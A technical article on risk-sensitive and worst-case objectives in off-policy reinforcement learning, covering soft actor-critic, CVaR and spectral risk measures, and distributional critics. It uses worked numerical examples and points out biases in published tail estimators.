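# Risk-sensitive and worst-case objectives in off-policy reinforcement learning

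## Returns, tails and learning from stored experience

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The usual aim is the highest total reward on average, but behaviour with a high average can still lead to rare disasters. A delivery robot that is quick on most trips but falls down the stairs on one trip in a hundred may still average better than a slower robot that never falls. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with a measure of the bad outcomes, such as the mean of the worst tenth of results. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, name finance, healthcare and robotics as fields where such risks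 need managing.

Off-policy learning trains an agent on experience collected by other policies, usually the agent's own earlier versions. It suits the same fields, because collecting new experience there costs money, wears out hardware or endangers people. Methods that combine tail objectives with off-policy learning build on ordinary reinforcement learning and on the theory of risk measures from finance.

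### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, a reward r for each step, and the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Each step of interaction yields a transition, written (s, a, r, s′) in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An episode is a sequence of transitions from a starting state to a final one.

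The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some point onward:

Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The return Z is a random variable. The same action in the same state can lead to different returns because the environment responds by chance and the policy may pick actions at random.

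Most algorithms keep only the mean of Z. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π(·|s′)

The value of an action, Q, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the next state is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. The two possible totals are 10 and 1, so Q is 5.5. An action that always gave a total of 5.5 would have the same Q. Averaging removes this difference in risk, which risk-sensitive methods try to preserve.

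### Why stored transitions save interaction

An on-policy method updates the policy using data that the current policy has just collected. After the update, those data come from an outdated policy, so the method must collect more. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* that popular on-policy algorithms require new samples for nearly every update, so hard tasks take a very large number of samples.

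An off-policy method stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, so each transition can be used in many updates. The Bellman equation allows this because the stored r and s′ are a fair sample of what follows action a in state s, whichever policy chose a. Only the next action a′ depends on the current policy, and the program can sample it from that policy without interacting with the environment.

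Reusing experience matters most on physical machines. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot to walk from about 160,000 steps of experience, roughly 400 episodes or two hours of real time, without first training it in simulation. However, the buffer holds states that old policies visited, which the current policy may not visit, and training neural networks on off-policy data is prone to instability. In offline learning, the agent relies entirely on a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Moghimi and Ku stress the resulting mismatch between the states and actions in the data and those that the learned policy would produce.

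### Soft actor-critic

Many risk-sensitive methods build on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) describes it as one of the field's standard methods. SAC trains two kinds of neural network together, a critic that estimates Q and an actor that is the policy.

SAC's objective adds a bonus for randomness to the reward:

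maximise E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + βH(π(·|sₜ)))]

Here H is the entropy of the policy, the expected value of −log π(a|s). It is high when the policy spreads probability over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. The temperature β (α in the original paper) sets how much entropy is worth in units of reward. As β goes to 0, the objective reduces to the ordinary one. The entropy bonus keeps the agent exploring, and Haarnoja and colleagues report that it speeds up learning considerably.

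To train the critic, the program draws a transition (s, a, r, s′) from the buffer, samples a′ from the current actor and forms a target:

y = r + γ(min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′)) − β log π(a′|s′))

It then moves each critic's estimate of Q(s, a) towards y by gradient descent on the squared difference. Say the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, the two estimates of Q(s′, a′) are 10 and 12, log π(a′|s′) is −1.5 and β is 0.2. The entropy term adds 0.3 to the smaller estimate, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10.3 ≈ 11.2.

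The primes on Q₁′ and Q₂′ denote target networks, copies of the two critics that change slowly because their weights are a moving average of the critics' weights. The program computes y from these copies because, if it used the critics' latest weights, each update would shift the target too. Training the actor to choose actions with high Q-values also leads it to choose actions whose Q-values are overestimated, and taking the smaller of two separately trained estimates counteracts that bias. Haarnoja and colleagues could solve even their hard tasks with a single critic, but using two made training significantly faster.

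The actor minimises

E[β log π(a|s) − Q(s, a)]

where the states s come from the buffer and the actions a from the current actor. The Q term pulls the policy towards actions with high value, and the log term penalises it for concentrating on them. With no restriction on the form of the policy, the best compromise gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β). For two actions with Q-values 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, while a temperature of 0.2 gives 0.993 and 0.007. In continuous action spaces the actor is usually a Gaussian whose mean and spread come from a network. The program writes the action as a function of the state and some random noise, a = f(ε; s), so that the gradient of Q with respect to the action flows back into the actor's weights. That step will matter later, because a different function of the return can take the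 place of Q.

A good β is hard to choose by hand. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by ten, and the size of typical returns also grows as the agent improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore fix a target entropy H̄ in place of β, and adjust β by gradient descent on

J(β) = E[−β log π(a|s) − βH̄]

The slope of J is the policy's current entropy minus the target. If the entropy is 0.4 and the target is 1, the slope is −0.6, so gradient descent raises β, which pushes the actor towards randomness. If the entropy exceeds the target, β falls. The target applies to the entropy averaged over states, so the policy can have low entropy where one action is clearly best and high entropy where several are about equally good.

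On simulated control benchmarks, SAC matched the competing algorithms on easier tasks and beat them by a wide margin on harder ones, in both learning speed and final return. Haarnoja and colleagues compared average return over five training runs, with one test episode per run at each checkpoint. The shaded bands in their plots run from the lowest to the highest of the five returns, so they mix differences between training runs with luck within single episodes. Five episodes are also too few to reliably reveal a failure that happens one time in a hundred. The results therefore support SAC as a way to raise mean return, but they don't measure the tail of the return distribution.

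### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Take a policy that produces these ten returns with equal probability:

−50, 0, 5, 8, 10, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30

Their mean is 6. An ordinary critic estimates only the mean, so it would assign the same value to a policy that always returned 6. Two measures from finance distinguish these policies, and both need a risk level α, the fraction of outcomes treated as the worst.

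Value-at-risk (VaR) is the quantile that bounds the worst fraction α of returns. At α = 0.2, the worst fraction consists of −50 and 0, and any number from 0 to 5 can serve as the quantile. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the upper end, 5. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction, here (−50 + 0)/2 = −25.

VaR and CVaR respond very differently to the size of an extreme loss. If the −50 becomes −500, VaR does not change, but CVaR drops to −250. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes VaR as the smallest loss among the worst cases and CVaR as the expected loss among them.

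| Risk level α | What enters the average | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −50 | −50 |
| 0.15 | −50 and half of the 0 | −33.3 |
| 0.2 | −50, 0 | −25 |
| 0.5 | the five lowest returns | −5.4 |
| 1 | all ten | 6 |

At α = 1 CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the worst possible outcome. A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or below VaR, which is correct for a continuous distribution. In the row for 0.15, however, the quantile is 0, so the shortcut would average −50 and 0 to get −25, which covers 20% of the probability instead of 15%. The proper definition counts only enough of the boundary outcome to make up α. Acerbi and Tasche call this properly defined quantity expected shortfall and report it as a positive loss, whereas Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, reserves the name CVaR for the shortcut. In reinforcement learning "CVaR"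 nearly always means the proper version. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, worked out the theory for distributions that come from scenarios or finite samples, which applies to any critic that stores a return distribution as a finite list of numbers.

CVaR also has a second formula, which needs no sorting of outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[(y − Z)₊] }

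(y − Z)₊ is the shortfall of Z below y, or zero if Z is above y. At y = 0, only the return of −50 falls short, by 50, so the expected shortfall below y is 50/10 = 5. The formula gives 0 − 5/0.2 = −25, as before. At y = 5, the shortfalls are 55 and 5 and their expectation is 6, so the formula again gives 5 − 6/0.2 = −25. The result is lower outside the interval from 0 to 5, for example −30 at y = −10 and −26.5 at y = 8.

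The maximum is at VaR because of how the two terms change as y increases. If y rises by a small amount, the first term grows by that amount, and the second subtracts an additional P(Z < y)/α times that amount. Raising y therefore increases the total as long as the probability below y is less than α, and it stops doing so at VaR. The formula thus yields VaR along with CVaR. It is useful in practice because, for a fixed y, the only unknown is an ordinary expectation, which can be estimated from samples and optimised with existing reinforcement learning tools.

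For costs the bad tail is the upper one. Let C be the cost-return, the discounted sum of safety costs that some methods keep apart from reward. VaR is then the level that C exceeds with probability α, and the formula turns over:

CVaR_α(C) = min over y of { y + (1/α) E[(C − y)₊] }

If a policy has zero cost in eight episodes out of ten and costs of 10 and 40 in the other two, its mean cost is 5 and its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 25. The policy therefore satisfies a limit of 10 on mean cost but violates the same limit on CVaR. Work on losses often uses 1 − α as the level, so a "95% CVaR" of cost corresponds to α = 0.05.

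### Coherence and spectral risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. For returns, where a higher value ρ(Z) is better, Luo and Delage state them as follows:

- Monotonicity: if Z₁ never exceeds Z₂, then ρ(Z₁) ≤ ρ(Z₂).
- Translation invariance: adding a constant c to the return adds c to ρ.
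- Positive homogeneity: multiplying the return by a factor λ ≥ 0 multiplies ρ by λ.
- Concavity: the ρ of a weighted average of two returns is at least the weighted average of their ρ values.

Concavity and homogeneity together imply that ρ(Z₁ + Z₂) ≥ ρ(Z₁) + ρ(Z₂), so the value of two pooled risks is never lower than the sum of their separate values. CVaR has all four properties, but VaR lacks concavity. Take two independent gambles, each of which loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise pays nothing. At α = 0.05, the VaR of each is 0 because the probability of a loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one loses is 7.84%, so the VaR of the sum is −100, which is below the sum of the separate VaRs, 0. CVaR is −80 for each gamble and about −103 for the pair, which is above the sum of the separate CVaRs, −160.

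Acerbi and Tasche hold that a quantity without these properties should not be called a risk measure. Their reasons come largely from banking, where a regulator adds up the risks of branches, and from portfolio problems, where a convex risk surface has no false minima. Neither reason fully applies to reinforcement learning, because an agent has no branch risks to add up and a neural-network policy makes the optimisation non-convex whatever the measure. The better argument for CVaR here is that it reflects how bad the outcomes in the tail are.

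CVaR does ignore everything above the tail. Raise the best of the ten returns from 30 to 300 and the mean climbs from 6 to 33, but CVaR at α = 0.2 stays at −25. Moghimi and Ku count this blindness to success as a major drawback. Spectral risk measures, which Acerbi introduced, soften it. They are weighted averages of the quantiles of Z:

ρ_φ(Z) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) F⁻¹(u) du

F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of Z, and φ is a weighting function that is never negative, never increases with u, and integrates to 1. Acerbi proved that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when φ meets these conditions, so worse outcomes must get at least as much weight as better ones. Setting φ to 1/α up to u = α and 0 beyond gives CVaR, and a constant φ gives the mean. VaR is not coherent because it puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on the worse ones. Mixtures of the mean and CVaR are coherent. For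 example, half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.2 gives the ten returns a score of −9.5, and unlike CVaR alone, this score rises when the best returns improve.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

In this literature, "worst case" refers to three concerns, which rest on two kinds of uncertainty. Chance (aleatoric) uncertainty is randomness that remains even when the agent knows the environment perfectly. Knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. An agent that initially considers all success rates equally likely and then sees 9 successes in 10 tries estimates the rate at 0.83, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. After 900 successes in 1,000 tries, that standard deviation is under 0.01, but the standard deviation of the next reward is still 0.3.

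Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning mainly concerns the tail of chance outcomes, which is the worst fraction α of the returns that a single policy produces in a single environment. VaR, CVaR and the spectral measures all describe this tail.

Robust reinforcement learning instead optimises for the least favourable environment in a set. An engineer who does not know how slippery the floor will be might specify a range of friction values and look for the policy with the best mean return under the worst value in the range. The two problems share some mathematics, because every coherent measure equals a minimum of ordinary expectations over reweighted probabilities, a fact that Luo and Delage use. For CVaR, the reweighting may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 0.2, the limit is fivefold, so an adversary would put half the weight on −50 and half on 0, and the expectation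 is −25 again. But this adversary only reweights outcomes that already occur in one environment, whereas the engineer's set represents uncertainty about which environment the agent is in. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes how to model that uncertainty without a worst case, by treating the environment's unknown parameters as a hidden state about which the agent holds a probability distribution.

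Haarnoja and colleagues credit SAC's entropy bonus with robustness of roughly this kind. Their walking robot trained only on flat ground and then coped with a slope, wooden blocks and steps. This is encouraging, but they tried only a few changes in terrain and did not search for the worst one. They also did not test the same robot on those obstacles after training it without the bonus.

The third concern is pessimism about the critic's own errors, as in SAC's minimum over two critics. This pessimism can be completely unrelated to the tail of chance outcomes. Suppose both critics estimate the mean of the ten returns as 6. The minimum is then 6, and nothing in the algorithm responds to the −50. Now suppose an action always returns 10, but the critics were trained on little data and estimate 4 and 16. The minimum is 4, although the action carries no chance risk and its true CVaR is 10 at every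 α. More data should bring those two estimates together, but it would not remove the risk of the −50 return in the first example.

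## How a critic learns the distribution of returns from stored data

The critic in soft actor-critic learns only the mean return of each state and action. A distributional critic estimates the whole distribution of the return Z, which is enough to compute CVaR or any other measure of the tail. It trains on the same stored transitions (s, a, r, s′) as an ordinary critic, but with a different target.

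### The distributional Bellman equation

Separate the first reward from the rest of the return:

Z = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …)

The bracket is itself a return, the one that starts from the next state and action. In a Markov decision process its distribution depends only on s′ and a′, so

Z(s, a) =ᴰ r + γZ(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π(·|s′)

The D means that the two sides are equal in distribution, so they take the same values with the same probabilities but need not agree in any single episode. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation. In the earlier example with a Q-value of 5.5, the distributional equation keeps the two possible totals, 10 and 1, each with probability one half. The distributional Bellman operator puts the current guess for Z into the right-hand side and takes the result as the new guess.

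The right-hand side is a mixture over all possible next states, but each stored transition contains only one of them. A critic therefore has to learn the mixture from individual samples, and only some training losses let it do this correctly.

### Why one step needs no correction and several steps do

A one-step target for the return distribution needs no reweighting, for the same reason as in the ordinary Bellman equation. Only the next action depends on the policy, and, as OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic* documentation stresses, the program samples that action from the current policy rather than taking it from the stored data.

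In a two-step target, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²Z(s₂, a₂), the reward r₁ and the state s₂ depend on a₁, which the old policy chose. Suppose the old policy took a dangerous shortcut half the time and the current policy takes it one time in ten. The stored data then contain the shortcut's crashes five times too often. The standard correction is an importance weight, the probability of a₁ under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. The weight is 0.2 for the shortcut and 1.8 for the alternative. An n-step target needs the product of n − 1 such ratios, and these products soon vary widely as n grows. Five ratios of 1.8 multiply to about 19, and five of 0.2 to about 0.0003.

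For a distributional critic, the importance weight has to multiply the sample's contribution to the loss. If a weight of 0.2 multiplied the return instead, a crash worth −50 would become an outcome of −10 that never happens. Multi-step targets remain popular because they propagate distant rewards faster. The Rainbow agent combines them with a categorical critic, according to *Fully Parameterized Quantile Function for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Without importance weights, though, the tail of the learned return distribution partly reflects policies the agent no longer uses.

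### Convergence in the Wasserstein distance

For a fixed policy, repeated application of the operator leads from any reasonable starting guess to the true distribution. The proof needs a distance between distributions. For returns, which are single numbers, the p-Wasserstein distance compares quantile functions:

W_p(Z₁, Z₂) = (∫₀¹ |F₁⁻¹(u) − F₂⁻¹(u)|ᵖ du)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap between the two distributions at the same quantile level u. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that the distributional Bellman operator for a fixed policy is a γ-contraction in the largest such distance over all states and actions. If two guesses differ by at most W at every state and action, they differ by at most γW after one application. The reward shifts both guesses equally, the discount multiplies the gap by γ, and mixing over next states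 cannot increase the largest gap. An initial error of 100 therefore falls below 1 within 44 applications at γ = 0.9 and within 459 at γ = 0.99.

The contraction guarantee does not extend to a critic that always assumes the action with the highest mean return. *A Distributional Perspective* shows that this critic's update is not a contraction in any metric over distributions. Suppose one action always returns 0 and another returns 10 or −10 with equal probability. Their means are equal, so a tiny change in either estimate can switch the chosen action and shift the predicted distribution by a 1-Wasserstein distance of 10. *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the result that the iterates still converge if the optimal policy is unique. In actor-critic methods, the guarantee covers the critic only while the actor is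 fixed, and in practice the actor changes after nearly every batch.

The theorem also assumes that the critic can represent any distribution. With two possible next states at every step, the number of possible returns can reach a million after 20 steps. A real critic can represent only a limited set of distributions, so it must approximate each target with one from that set, a step called projection. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that convergence then depends on whether the combination of the operator and the projection is a contraction.

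### The Gaussian critic and its variance target

The smallest addition to an ordinary critic is a second output for the variance. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained such a critic for simulated driving, and Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, used one for safety costs. Both treat the return as Gaussian with mean Q and variance V. The mean follows the ordinary Bellman equation. For the variance, square the distributional equation, take expectations and subtract Q²:

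V(s, a) = r² + 2γr E[Q(s′, a′)] + γ² E[V(s′, a′) + Q(s′, a′)²] − Q(s, a)²

For costs, c replaces r. For example, with a cost of 1, a discount of 0.9 and two equally likely successors whose returns have means 0 and 4 and no variance, the mean is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The variance is 1 + 3.6 + 0.81 × 8 − 7.84 = 3.24. This is correct because the possible totals are 1 and 4.6, each 1.8 away from the mean, and 1.8² = 3.24.

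Each stored transition contains only one of the two successors. For the successor with value 0, the formula gives a variance target of 1 − 7.84 = −6.84. For the one with value 4, it gives 4.6² − 7.84 = 13.32. These targets average to the correct variance, 3.24, but one of them is negative.

Both papers train the critic with the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the predicted and the target Gaussian. For single numbers it reduces to

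(Q_target − Q)² + (√V_target − √V)²

and −6.84 has no real square root. Tang and colleagues pass the critic's variance output through the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which keeps the prediction positive but leaves the target as it is, and they do not discuss negative targets. Any working implementation therefore needs a rule that these equations lack. The simplest is to replace negative targets with zero.

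Even with that floor, minimizing the loss does not give the right variance. The loss is lowest when √V equals the average of the square roots of the targets. Here that average is (0 + 3.65)/2 ≈ 1.82, which gives a variance of 3.33. This is close to the correct value of 3.24 only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. The floor raises the average target to 6.66, and taking square roots before averaging lowers the result.

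They don't cancel when the bad outcome is rare. Let the immediate cost be 0 and the successor be worth 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The mean is 0.9 and the true standard deviation is 2.7. The variance targets are −0.81 nine times in ten and 80.19 otherwise. With the floor, the average root is 0.1 × 8.95 ≈ 0.9, so the critic learns a third of the true standard deviation. For a Gaussian cost-return the tail estimate is

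CVaR_α(C) = Q + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α) √V

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At α = 0.1 the factor is 1.755, so the estimate is about 2.5. The true average of the worst tenth is 9. (As printed, the corresponding formula for rewards in Tang and colleagues evaluates φ and Φ at α itself. That gives a factor of 0.74 at α = 0.1, and 0.29 instead of 0 at α = 1.)

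Averaging the targets before taking the square root removes this bias. Minimizing the squared error between V and its target does this, because the error is lowest at the mean of the targets, and it works even when some targets are negative. The target can also be changed so that it is never negative. *Safe Option-Critic* (2018) cites a variance operator built on the square of the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between r + γQ(s′, a′) and Q(s, a). In the first example that difference is −1.8 or 1.8, so both one-sample targets are 3.24. A better loss is still needed, because in the rare-failure example these targets vary widely, and with the 2-Wasserstein loss the critic would learn a standard deviation of 1.62 instead of 2.7.

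Large targets also make the updates unstable. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (2023) attributes instability in the method's earlier Gaussian critic to random returns that give the gradients a high variance. The refined version clips sampled targets to a moving range. *FastDSAC* (2026), a method for humanoid control, removes this clipping so that the critic can learn the true scale of the randomness, and relies on large batches for stability. That seems better for estimating the tail, since clipping truncates the extreme returns that make it up.

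*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) uses variance estimators that cannot go negative and caps them at a fraction of the average size of Q. According to the paper, the cap is meant to contain spikes early in training, and the estimates later stay well below it. They may not stay below it when failures are rare. In the example above, the true variance is 7.29 and Q is 0.9, so if 0.9 were typical of Q, the cap would remove more than seven-eighths of the variance.

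### When the distribution has two peaks

A Gaussian with the right mean and variance can still have the wrong tail. In the rare-failure example, a Gaussian with the correct standard deviation of 2.7 gives a CVaR of 5.6 at α = 0.1, while the true value is 9. At α = 0.5 the Gaussian overestimates CVaR, giving 3.1 when the true value is 1.8. Yang and colleagues warn that when a Gaussian underestimates the upper tail of a cost distribution, the agent can settle on an unsafe policy. On a small test problem with two-peaked costs, their agent with a Gaussian critic exceeded its cost limit.

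Tang and colleagues use a Gaussian for the return from each state and action, which gives CVaR in closed form and saves time when every update needs it. They argue that its light tails do little harm because a collision has a fixed penalty of −50, so losses are bounded. They also point out that the returns from a state as a whole may still have several peaks, since each Gaussian describes only one action. But even for one state and action, a bounded loss can still form a second peak, because the other drivers in their simulator behave at random. For example, if a turn succeeds 98% of the time with a return of 40 and otherwise ends in a collision, the fitted Gaussian puts the average of the worst 2% at about +8, while the true value is −50.

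### Fixed outcomes with learned probabilities

C51, the categorical critic from *A Distributional Perspective*, makes no assumption about the number of peaks. It fixes 51 evenly spaced possible returns, called atoms, and the network outputs a probability for each. The operator moves each atom z to r + γz, which usually falls between two atoms. The projection then splits its probability between these neighbours in proportion to closeness. With atoms at whole numbers, a target of 4.6 gives 40% of its probability to 4 and 60% to 5. This preserves the mean but adds a variance of 0.24, and the projection slightly blurs the distribution again at every update.

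The critic minimizes the cross-entropy between the projected target and its prediction. Cross-entropy is linear in the target probabilities, so the best prediction is the average of the targets from many transitions, which is the required mixture. A Wasserstein loss lacks this property, so C51 does not use one, as *Distributional Advantage Actor-Critic* (2018) explains. For example, if the sampled outcomes are 1 and 4.6, the single distribution that minimizes the average squared 2-Wasserstein distance to them is a spike at 2.8, with no spread.

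*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) points out that C51 is not guaranteed to minimise any Wasserstein distance, even though the distributional Bellman operator contracts in that distance. Groom, Darvariu and colleagues note in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the analysis of C51's projection instead uses the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities rather than quantiles.

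For risk-sensitive use, the fixed range is the more practical concern. If the atoms run from −20 to 20, a return of −50 counts as −20. For the ten returns in the earlier example, CVaR at α = 0.2 then becomes −10 instead of −25. An engineer therefore has to know how bad the worst return can be before choosing the range. Widening the range without adding atoms leaves larger gaps between them, which blurs the learned distribution more.

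### Fixed probabilities with learned outcomes

QR-DQN, the method of *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fixes the probabilities and learns the outcomes. The critic outputs N numbers θ₁ to θ_N, each with probability 1/N, as estimates of the quantiles at the levels uᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2N). For N = 5 the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each estimate trains on the quantile loss

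ρ_u(δ) = |u − 1{δ < 0}| · |δ|, with δ = y − θ

where y is a sampled target and 1{δ < 0} is 1 if the target lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise. A gradient step raises θ by an amount proportional to u when the target lies above it, and lowers θ by an amount proportional to 1 − u when the target lies below. The two movements balance when a fraction u of the targets lies below θ, which makes θ the u-quantile.

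In the example with cost 1 and successors of value 0 and 4, the update targets are 1 and 4.6. The step size is 0.5, and the starting estimates are arbitrary.

| Level u | Starting estimate | After the target 4.6 | After the target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.15 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4.35 | 4.20 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.95 | 4.90 |

The first target moves the estimate at level 0.7 up by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the second moves it down by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Over many updates with smaller steps, the two lower estimates settle at 1 and the two upper ones at 4.6. The middle one may stop anywhere between them, since every value in that range is a median. The update depends only on whether each target is above or below the estimate, so it can learn the quantiles of the mixture from single transitions. The top estimate alone represents the worst fifth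 of costs, and it gives the correct CVaR of 4.6 at α = 0.2.

A full critic also estimates N quantiles for the next state, and the loss includes every pair of current and target quantiles. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes such a critic inside soft actor-critic, with N = 25. Its actor uses the mean of the quantiles, so a distributional critic does not by itself make an agent risk-averse.

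The quantile loss has a kink at zero. Its gradient keeps the same size however close the estimate is to the target, which makes the estimate jitter. Most implementations therefore use a Huber version, quadratic for errors up to a threshold h:

ρ_u^h(δ) = |u − 1{δ < 0}| · L_h(δ)/h

with L_h(δ) = δ²/2 if |δ| ≤ h, and h(|δ| − h/2) otherwise

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its cost critic with the Huber loss, whose minimum is not at the true quantile. In the two-target example at u = 0.9, the true quantile is 4.6, but the estimate settles at 4.49 with h = 1 and at 4.24 with h = 4, where every error falls in the quadratic part. At u = 0.1, the true quantile is 1 and the h = 4 estimate is 1.36. The Huber loss pulls the estimates of both tails towards the middle, so it understates the worst costs and overstates the worst returns. The effect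 depends on the size of h relative to the returns, so h = 1 would do almost no harm if costs were a hundred times larger.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They cite Rowland and colleagues (2019), who propose correcting it by imputation, which means reconstructing a distribution that fits the learned statistics before forming the next target. Yang and colleagues did not apply this correction and left the size of the bias in risk-averse learning to future work.

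### Implicit quantile networks and sampled CVaR

An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes the level u as an extra input and outputs the quantile at that level, so one network represents the whole quantile function. Training draws a level u for the estimate and a separate level u′ for the target, both uniformly between 0 and 1, and applies the quantile Huber loss to

δ = c + γC_{u′}(s′, a′) − C_u(s, a)

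Here C_u is the estimated u-quantile of the cost-return. For rewards, r and Z take the place of c and C.

CVaR is the average of the quantile function over the tail, so a program can estimate it by drawing K levels from the tail and averaging the network's outputs:

CVaR_α(C) ≈ (1/K) Σ C_{u_k}(s, a), with u_k uniform on [1 − α, 1]

For returns, the levels are drawn from [0, α]. With the ten earlier returns and α = 0.2, a level below 0.1 gives −50 and a level between 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0. If two of four draws fall in each half, the estimate equals the exact CVaR of −25. If three fall in the lower half, it is −37.5. The standard error is 12.5 with four draws and 4.4 with 32. Yang and colleagues sample only from the tail when they compute CVaR, but they train the critic on levels from the whole range.

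A critic with fixed levels averages its tail quantiles directly, but it may have very few of them. With N = 25, each estimate represents 4% of the probability, and the lowest level is 0.02. A failure with a probability of 1% does not change any of the 25 true quantiles, so the CVaR computed from them does not reflect it at any α, even after unlimited training. IQN has no such gaps between levels, but only about 1% of its training levels fall below 0.01.

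*Fully Parameterized Quantile Function* takes the third option, which is to learn the quantile levels themselves. Yang and colleagues expected this to approximate the distribution better in theory, but they chose IQN because it had performed better and needed less tuning in earlier experiments.

### How accurate the estimated tail is

Even a perfect loss leaves sampling error, and this error is usually larger in a thin tail. For n independent samples, the standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately

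√(u(1 − u)/n) / f

where f is the probability density at the quantile. With 1,000 samples from a standard normal distribution, that is 0.04 for the median and 0.12 for the 1% quantile. The factor u(1 − u) is smaller in the tail, but the density falls much faster.

Theory for quantile critics, whose targets also depend on other estimates, is still limited, but recent papers have begun to extend it. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the statistical foundations of these critics as relatively underdeveloped and analyses how they behave with both finite and very large samples. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that low density can amplify the error of a single quantile, and examines whether averaging over all quantile levels compensates for instability at the extremes.

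The 1-Wasserstein error averages over all quantile levels, so it can be small even when the error in CVaR is large. CVaR averages the quantile function over only a fraction α of the levels, so its error can be as large as the 1-Wasserstein error divided by α. At α = 0.05, a critic with a 1-Wasserstein error of 0.5 may be wrong about CVaR by 10. Convergence in the Wasserstein distance therefore implies that the critic's estimate of the tail eventually becomes accurate, but the bound at any point in training is weak when α is small.

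Groom and colleagues compared how accurately flow critics and older kinds of critic recovered the return distribution under a fixed policy. A flow critic starts from a random number and moves it in small steps, along directions that a network has learned, until it becomes a sample of the return. Standard training pairs starting numbers with target returns at random. Groom and colleagues instead sort both sets and pair them by rank, so that the training loss controls the 2-Wasserstein distance to the target distribution. Sorting made an otherwise identical flow critic more accurate, which led to better decisions when they depended on a peak or a tail of the distribution. The sorted critic also improved substantially on an earlier flow critic, but it only approached the accuracy of the classical distributional critics. Sorting doesn't solve the problem of learning from single transitions, because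 it is done separately within each stored transition. Where one action can lead to several next states, a starting number at the 0.9 quantile may be paired with a target of 1 on one visit and 4.6 on the next.

Design choices made for other reasons can also change the estimated tail of the distribution. Truncated quantile critics pool the quantiles of several networks and drop the highest ones when computing the target, to reduce overestimation of returns. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) instead drops the lowest quantiles of the cost, so that its estimates tend to be too high rather than too low. This pessimism is meant to allow for the critic's errors rather than for randomness in the outcomes, but it also changes the CVaR estimate.

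The choice of optimiser can also affect how accurately a critic estimates the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) trains its reward critics with an optimiser that deliberately adds noise. When the same optimiser trained the IQN cost critic, quantile regression became unstable, the CVaR estimates became inaccurate and the agent violated its constraints, so the final method trains that critic with a conventional optimiser. With a simulator, one can check a critic's tail estimate directly by restarting many times from the same state and action and comparing the worst outcomes with the estimate. But at α = 0.01, 10,000 runs yield only 100 tail outcomes for a single state and action.

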